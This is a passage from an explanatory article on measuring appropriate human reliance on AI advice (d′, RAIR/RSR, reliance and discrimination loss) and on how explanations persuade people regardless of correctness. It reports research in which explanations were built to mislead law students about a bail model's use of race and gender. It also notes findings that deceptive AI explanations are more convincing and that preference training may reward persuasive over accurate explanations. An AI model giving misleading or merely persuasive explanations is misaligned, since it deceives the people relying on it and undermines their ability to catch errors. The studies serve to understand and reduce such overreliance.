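It is negative for someone who tends to accept and positive for someone who tends to reject. Neither formula works for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because the bell curve places those rates infinitely far out. The usual correction adds half to the count and one to the total, so someone who accepted 20 wrong answers out of 20 would have a rate of 20.5/21, or about 98%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) gives this correction and uses d′ to measure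 how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

In a hypothetical study, people judge 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer from the AI gets the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
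| Agreement with the AI | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Underreliance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| c | −0.34 | −1.06 |

The explanations make people worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though agreement and accuracy both rise. A designer who looks only at those two measures might conclude that the explanations work. But the explanations make people more willing to accept any advice, and this raises accuracy only because most of the advice is right. People would be more accurate, at 80%, if they accepted every answer without reading the explanations.

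If the AI is right in a share a of cases, accuracy is

a × H + (1 − a) × (1 − F)

If the AI is right half the time (a = 0.5) and acceptance rates stay the same, the accuracy of final decisions falls from 62.5% without explanations to 55% with them. Explanations make no difference to accuracy when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. In practice, people might accept less advice from a worse system, but only if they notice that it makes more mistakes.

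Even at 80%, whether the explanations help depends on how much harm each kind of error does. They lead people to accept 12 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the wrong answer is "benign", the explanations do more harm than good. Therefore, neither agreement nor accuracy alone can show that people rely on a system appropriately.

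In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

### Taking the first answer into account

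Error rates still count some decisions that have little to do with advice. If the doctor and the system both mistake a cancer for a harmless lump, her final answer counts as overreliance, although she would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice. From the rest they calculate two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

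RAIR = times she switched to the right answer / times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

RSR = times she kept the right answer / times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each read the same 100 scans. Both are right on 65, only the system is right on 20, only the doctor is right on 10, and both are wrong on 5. After seeing the system's advice, the doctor switches to its answer on 12 of the 20 scans where only the system was right, so her RAIR is 0.6. She keeps her own answer on 7 of the 10 scans where only she was right, so her RSR is 0.7.

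She now gets 65 + 12 + 7 = 84 scans right. Alone she got 75, so the advice has helped, but the system alone got 85. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for appropriate reliance, under which the person with advice must do better than both the person alone and the system alone. To beat the system, what she adds by resisting wrong advice has to exceed what she loses by resisting right advice:

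RSR × (scans where only she was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (scans where only the system was right)

For this doctor, that means 7 > 8, so she just misses.

RAIR and RSR are most informative together because anything that makes people more willing to switch to the AI's advice will tend to raise RAIR and lower RSR. In Schemmer and colleagues' data, for example, participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they showed only features. That result alone would favor examples, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation.

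Researchers can also calculate d′ from disagreements alone, with RAIR as H and 1 − RSR as F. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) define the two rates this way in *Beyond AI advice*. Across ten datasets, they found that people adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. On this evidence, people are weak at telling right advice from wrong and are reluctant to change an answer once they have chosen it.

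That reluctance may come partly from having people answer before they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through a case may react differently from someone who sees the advice straight away, either because they cling to their first answer or because they are better prepared to spot a mistake. Many doctors will see the system's label as soon as they open the scan, so an experiment that makes them answer first could underestimate how often they accept wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using a model of unaided decisions to predict what people would have answered, but that would also be an approximation.

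### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

All of these measures are based on the outcome of a decision. If the doctor follows the system because she has excellent reasons to think it is right about a scan, and it is wrong, she has still overrelied by the definitions above. The framework that Benk and Sokol criticise, from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), instead compares her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

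Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then calculate four average scores, which can give more weight to some errors than to others:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's first answer.
- R, the benchmark, is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing between the two answers case by case.
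- Rᵐ is what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to choose the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case is R − R₀. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall by this amount and split it into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

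Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

In the example of the doctor with 100 scans, each correct answer earns one point. Her baseline is 85, the system's own score, and she scored 84. She and the system disagreed on 30 scans, and she switched to its answer on 15 of them. Suppose the ideal decision-maker would switch on 22 and score 91, but would score only 88 if limited to 15 switches. The doctor's reliance loss is then (91 − 88)/6, or 0.5, because she lost three points by switching too rarely. Her discrimination loss is (88 − 84)/6, or about 0.67, because she lost four points by switching on the wrong scans. The losses add up to more than 1 because she scored below her baseline.

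The two losses call for different remedies. Telling the doctor how accurate the system is might persuade her to switch more often, but it would help her less in choosing the right scans. Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people accepted too much advice. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

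The reanalysis also exposed a design flaw in an older experiment, in which Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether explanations help people improve on the AI, since no explanation could have helped them do so by much.

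An explanation gives the ideal decision-maker no new information, because she already knows how reliable the system is on every kind of case. The doctor doesn't know this, so a faithful heat map might still bring her closer to the ideal. But the ideal may be unattainable. Each hotel review or exam question is different, so Guo and colleagues had to estimate how well someone could choose. Their main estimate assumes the right choice in each case is knowable, which gives the highest possible estimate of discrimination loss. They also made a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions. Even so, a large discrimination loss may be partly due to participants lacking knowledge they had no way to acquire.

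### Competing definitions

Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments on appropriate reliance published from 2018 to 2025 and kept 22 that measured it objectively. They sort them by three views. Ten studies take the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final decision. Ten take Schemmer and colleagues' view, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. Two take the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or detrimental. The same decision can get very different labels:

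| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

In the dominance view, "over-reliance" can be a good thing, which is confusing for anyone who has read the other papers. Overreliance rates can also mislead, because they depend on how they are calculated. In the example of the doctor with 100 scans, the system was wrong on 15, and her final answer matched its wrong answer on 8, so her overreliance rate is 53%. If the experimenter counts only the 10 of those 15 scans that she first read correctly, her final answer matched the system's on 3, and the rate is 30%.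 The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 3 scans by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10%. A reader who compared these figures across three papers might think that one group of doctors was five times as gullible as another.

Most of the 22 studies used several measures. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance, so researchers have paid more attention to people who accept bad advice than to people who reject good advice. Twenty also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or mental effort. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings can't establish whether reliance was appropriate, though they don't object to collecting them.

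The choice of participants and tasks is a bigger problem when applying these studies to doctors. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and in about 45% the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. These experiments can show how people treat advice on subjects they know little about, but a radiologist has knowledge that might help her catch a bad explanation.

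Nearly all the measures also assume that each case has one right answer and that people either accept the advice or reject it. But a language model's draft of a medical report may correctly identify a lump, get its size wrong and omit a second one. Raees and Papangelis found very little work on how to measure appropriate reliance on this kind of advice.

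## How explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right

An explanation can lead a doctor to accept more of an AI system's advice without making her any better at telling good advice from bad. To check the advice using a heat map, she has to decide whether the tissue under the red patch looks malignant and whether the network might have based its answer on something else. She can much more easily take the fact that the system gave a reason, or that the reason is long, fluent and confident, as a sign of competence. People judge one another this way because someone who knows a subject can usually explain it well. The shortcut fails if a system explains its wrong answers as well as its right ones, since the doctor will then accept more of both.

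### True, empty and misleading reasons

In an early study of automation, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to say, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who had learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

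When the aid was reliable, the explanation did some good, because it stopped people from giving up a useful tool over a few errors. But people can know why a system errs without knowing how often it does. If a vendor tells the doctor that its system sometimes mistakes scar tissue for a tumour, she may feel that she understands its mistakes, whether it makes them on one scan in a hundred or one in five.

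Reasons may persuade people even when they contain no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, who asked people at a library copying machine to let someone else go first. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed, almost the same as the 94% who agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Langer and colleagues thought that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to, such as a bigger request.

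Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, for instance that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read how the app worked out her calories and how certain it was. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

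These groups are tiny, and one of the empty explanations included a promise that following the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad after reading this said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been persuaded by the promise rather than by simply being given a reason. Real explanations also seem to have done somewhat better, since six people who received them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three who received empty ones.

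A larger experiment supports only part of the idea. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. After each practice case, the system showed the right answer. One group also read an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. Another read a useful one, such as that this person would live long and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments. A third group read no explanation. On a later test without help, the group given useful explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none.

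People given useful explanations and people given empty ones were equally satisfied with the system that wrote them, although only the useful explanations taught people anything. But people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people with none, which Shymanski and colleagues had not expected. They measured satisfaction, not trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, a 2025 experiment, measured trust and found that it rose significantly whether the explanations were rules, pictures or text. The experiment compared trust with its level in an earlier phase without explanations, so some of the increase may have come from practice with the system.

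An informative explanation can also mislead. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built rules for predicting whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The rules used race and gender, which law students had said such a system should most clearly leave out. They ignored past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted it to use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then wrote three explanations of these rules that differed in which features they mentioned. Forty-one of the students each saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

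Only 9.1% of the students who saw the model's real rules trusted it. When the explanation left out race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates, 70% did. When it mentioned jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender, 88% did. When it mentioned all four, only 10% did. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance.

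All three explanations gave the same prediction as the real rules in at least 97% of cases. This is possible because other facts about a defendant can serve as proxies for race and gender. Suppose that a forbidden feature x₂ always has the same value as a permitted feature x₁. If the model predicts "risky" whenever x₂ ≥ 0, a false explanation with the rule x₁ ≥ 0 gives the same prediction for every defendant, so comparing predictions can't show that it is false. A high score for imitating the model, which LIME is also designed to achieve, therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation names the features the model uses.

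The law students clearly read the explanations carefully, since they rejected the model whenever they saw race and gender in it. But they could not tell when an explanation was misleading, because they had no way to compare it with the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to deceive, but explanations can also mislead people unintentionally. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations meant to build users' trust often misreport what the model computes.

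### Persuasive wording

Language models can write explanations in any style, so experimenters can make an explanation more persuasive without changing the prediction. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people. Half judged whether students would pass a class, and half whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A quarter saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on their group. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

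Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and be less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Reliance, measured as the share of cases in which people chose the AI's answer, was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase with somewhat persuasive explanations was borderline, and extremely persuasive ones brought no clear increase, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. All three styles of explanation were similar in length, so length is unlikely to account for these differences.

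With explanations, people relied more on the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and the increase for wrong predictions was as large or, in some cases, larger. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated, but it could explain why accuracy did not improve. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so accuracy would stay exactly the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. But if both rose by 5 percentage points, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. The flat accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that explanations made people less discerning.

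Two other results are consistent with this but not conclusive. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, which would be a drawback in a busy clinic even if accuracy stayed the same.

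### Arguments for one side and for both

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects but mostly could not solve the problems. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a reasoning trace, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

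There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries, explanations and arguments. In the table below, the paper uses "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. d′ is higher when people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and c is more negative when they are readier to accept answers in general.

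| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
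| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures, people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, at 47.3%. That is close to the 50% someone would get by accepting every answer or tossing a coin.

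The share of wrong answers people accept is a fairer test of whether explanations mislead them than false trust, which also depends on how many right answers they accept. People accepted slightly more wrong answers with supporting explanations than with the answer alone (58.0% against 54.2%), and traces made no difference (54.0%). Traces made people accept more answers overall, but nearly all of the increase was in right answers. Measured by d′, people who read traces were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who read both sides. The two conditions differed mainly in c, which measures how ready people are to accept an answer. People who read both sides were about as ready to accept an answer as people given no explanation.

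None of these differences is very secure. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so it could be off by about 10 points in either direction. The 3.8-point gap between supporting explanations and the answer alone has a margin of error of about 14 points. Palod and colleagues would have needed roughly 600 people in each condition to detect a 4-point difference reliably. They compared showing arguments for and against the answer with each of the other conditions on three measures, and two of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. People accepted fewer wrong answers after reading both sides than after reading a supporting explanation (p = 0.017), and they were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 comparisons.

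The study therefore gives some reason to think that a one-sided case for a wrong answer is riskier than a two-sided one. It can't show that explanations make people accept more wrong answers than they would with no explanation. For that claim, Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues that used general knowledge questions. Explanations by language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers.

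The length of an explanation may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. People accepted 64.5% of answers that came with a full trace and 58.5% of those that came with a summary, a difference that could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models wrote texts of very different lengths when asked for different persuasive styles, and limiting the length could make the texts less persuasive. However, in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals, people who read full explanations trusted the system less than people who read none, even though the system was trustworthy. Shorter explanations of why the program had chosen one action over another earned more trust than the full ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or too complex, which would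 fit Kizilcec's finding that disappointed learners lost trust when they saw all the figures behind their grades.

### Confident tone

A confident tone may discourage readers from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short text about a moral situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted one error in the rest, which was an important missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the wording, making it hedged ("perhaps", "might"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

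People noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact texts. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page, and some people may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common mistake in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

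People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively on a seven-point scale, and agreement with the verdict did not change significantly either.

These figures probably include the intact texts, though, because people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed texts on average, well above the rate for any of the three tones. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, if confident wording made people less inclined to report an error whether or not there was one. Fewer false alarms probably don't explain the whole drop, because it was largest for omissions. People probably miss more errors in everyday use, when nobody asks them whether the text contains one.

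Readers who missed an error trusted the text almost as much as readers of intact texts did (an average of 3.12, compared with 3.23), while those who reported the error averaged 1.99. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Chanda and colleagues similarly found that dermatologists trusted the melanoma system when they agreed with it. Park and colleagues did not control who noticed the errors, so they can't tell whether agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully or whether finding an error makes them disagree.

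### When people notice a bad explanation

People's ability to spot an unfaithful explanation, one that has little to do with how the model reached its answer, seems to depend on what they can compare it with. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones, as long as they saw each response on its own, which is also how the doctor sees each heat map.

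Knowing something about the task also helps people avoid being misled. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose results were hard to judge. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the prediction, and they more often changed their own predictions to match the system's. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lacked prior knowledge. Deliberate lies can be even more persuasive, as the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) indicates.

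People are harder to fool when they have opinions of their own. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, one that was plausible but unfaithful. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition.

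The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues had a similar result. It measured whether people changed their labels after seeing the classifier's answer. People with the 76% classifier followed it most when the highlighted words were faithful and resisted it most when the words were random. With the classifier that was almost always wrong, the highlights made no difference to whether people changed their labels either. Anyone can read a tweet and see whether it is offensive. Shymanski and colleagues mention a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw meaningful heat maps for an image task differed significantly in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones.

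The doctor is somewhere in between. She knows far more about breast tissue than the high-school graduates knew about the exam problems, so she might well notice if a patch was on healthy tissue. But she is most likely to need the system's help with scans she finds hard to judge, and on those scans she has the least knowledge to check the explanation against.

### Whether a good explanation is a sign of a good answer

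It may be reasonable to judge a system by how it explains itself. Nobody has time to check everything, and Lee and See argue that trust helps people cope with automation too complex for them to follow in full. Researchers usually assume that people trust what they understand, but *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people may also need trust because explaining is difficult. If so, a doctor can reasonably take a clear explanation as a good sign without checking its content, as long as clear explanations are more common with right answers than with wrong ones.

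This can be put as a formula:

odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before × (how often the cue comes with right answers / how often it comes with wrong answers)

Suppose a colleague is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. She gives a clear reason for 80% of her right answers but only 40% of her wrong ones, because it is hard to argue well for something false. Hearing a clear reason therefore doubles the odds that she is right to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If an AI system is also right 80% of the time but explains its right and wrong answers equally clearly, a clear explanation leaves the chance that it is right at 80%. A person needs some skill and effort to bluff, but a language model can easily write a fluent case for either answer.

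The data from Palod and colleagues allow a rough test of this. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The reported percentages imply that people found the reasoning trace helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. With a ratio of about 1.2, a helpful trace should have raised the chance that an answer was right from 50% to only about 55%. Yet people accepted 87% of answers with traces they found helpful and 36% of the others, a much larger difference than the weak link between helpfulness and correctness justified.

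Supporting explanations were even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. People found them helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so the rating gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. This isn't surprising, because the model that wrote them had instructions to explain why the answer was correct, whatever the answer was. One weakness of the comparison is that people rated the explanations after judging the answers. Someone who had just rejected an answer may have called its explanation unhelpful for that reason, which would exaggerate how much people relied on whether an explanation seemed helpful.

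Palod and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, though they did not test this. Developers train language models partly on what users like, and users like explanations that make them feel they understand. Such training could make explanations more convincing without making the answers more accurate.

It is less clear whether tone is a useful cue. The models that Park and colleagues examined leaned towards certainty, using words of certainty in roughly 35–50% of their texts and hedges in 24–48%. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues, who found that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on specialised tasks. But an overconfident model's tone can still be informative. If a model wrote "definitely" for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the word would raise the odds that an answer was right by half, even though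 the model overused it. To judge how informative a confident tone is, the doctor would need figures like these for the system she uses, on scans like hers.

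## When explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can also help the doctor by giving her something to check. Suppose the AI system labels a scan "malignant", explains that a lump has grown by four millimetres since last year, and marks the edges of the lump on both scans. She can measure the lump herself. If the system has confused it with a different lump on the older scan, she will probably notice, even if the explanation is confidently worded.

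Explanations help people catch errors under three conditions. The explanation must differ when the answer is wrong, as it does here if the marks sit on two different lumps. The doctor must know enough about breast scans to see the difference. Checking the explanation must also take her less time and effort than reading the scan unaided, or she may as well ignore the system. Researchers worked out these conditions largely from experiments in which explanations failed to help.

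### Two early disappointments

Many researchers expected that people who could see how a model works would notice when it went wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this by asking people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model added up amounts for each flat's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but their predictions were the same for almost every flat.

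In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the figures of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's figures stayed closer to this bad price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

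Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures distracted people from the flat itself. In a third experiment, people priced every flat before they saw the model, and those who then saw its figures corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some people saw a note about a flat's unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the figures essentially disappeared. So people could recognise the problem once they looked at the flat. The model's figures were the same for every flat, so they could not have alerted people to it.

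Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in other studies reporting that explanations improved decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Any explanation that persuaded people to accept more of the AI's answers would have looked like a success.

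Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

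On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. When highlights from LIME were added, people were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

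These participants earned bonuses for accuracy, so they had a reason to look for mistakes, but the explanations often contained few signs of a mistake. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option in the same concise style, so arguments for wrong answers looked much like arguments for right ones.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing it make obvious errors. They proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

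### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on that experiment, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system's answer is only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the system also draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

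Computer scientists know many problems of this kind, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. However, a check may be able to confirm that a solution exists without being able to rule one out. If a route crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. How much a route helps also depends on the question. If the person has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't help much. Fok and Weld predict that she would need to see the shortest route to each of the three, but they did not test this.

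The same kind of explanation can therefore settle one question but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle where Einstein was born, but one from a film review can't settle whether the critic liked the film, because the critic may call it terrible in the next paragraph. Fok and Weld describe two ways such highlights fail to help people. When an AI system gives a believable reason for a wrong answer, the person sees no sign of the error. If the system instead gives a bad reason for a correct answer, she may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

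To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier user studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not allow this, people with the AI beat both only three times, and in those three cases they also did so when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The theory fits all 29 results, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

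Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, they don't think an explanation has to be faithful to help with a single decision. A correct route through a maze is useful even if the system found the exit another way. Faithful explanations may still help engineers find faults or judge whether a model will work on new cases. A faithful heat map might therefore help the doctor's hospital decide whether to buy the system without helping her decide about the scan in front of her.

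For many important questions, an explanation can't let people check the answer the way a route through a maze does. Nobody can verify today that a defendant will commit a crime next year. Fok and Weld include medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not allow verification. For example, a dermatologist using the melanoma system that Chanda and colleagues tested could check that the black dots it outlined were there, but this would not confirm the diagnosis, because harmless moles can have suspicious features too. Doctors still agreed with most of the system's wrong diagnoses.

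Finding an error also leaves the person with the original problem. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery reaches

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

and Blake reaches only 55%. Both tell good advice from bad perfectly, but Blake often has nothing better to put in its place.

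### Whether checking is worth the effort

Even when people can check an answer, they may decide not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. For example, an AI system might explain its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, but someone who can't judge the total from a photo will also struggle to judge the ingredients.

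Some simple arithmetic shows when checking saves time. Let s be the time it takes to solve a problem unaided, k the time it takes to check an explanation, and a the share of the AI's answers that are right. A person who checks every answer, and solves the problem herself whenever the check fails, spends on average

k + (1 − a) × s

Suppose a person checks an AI's solution to a maze and solves the maze herself if the solution is wrong. On average, this saves time only if the time to check is less than the time to solve multiplied by the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a large maze takes 100 seconds to solve and 20 seconds to check, she spends an average of 40 seconds per maze instead of 100. If a small maze takes 10 seconds to solve and 8 to check, she saves no time.

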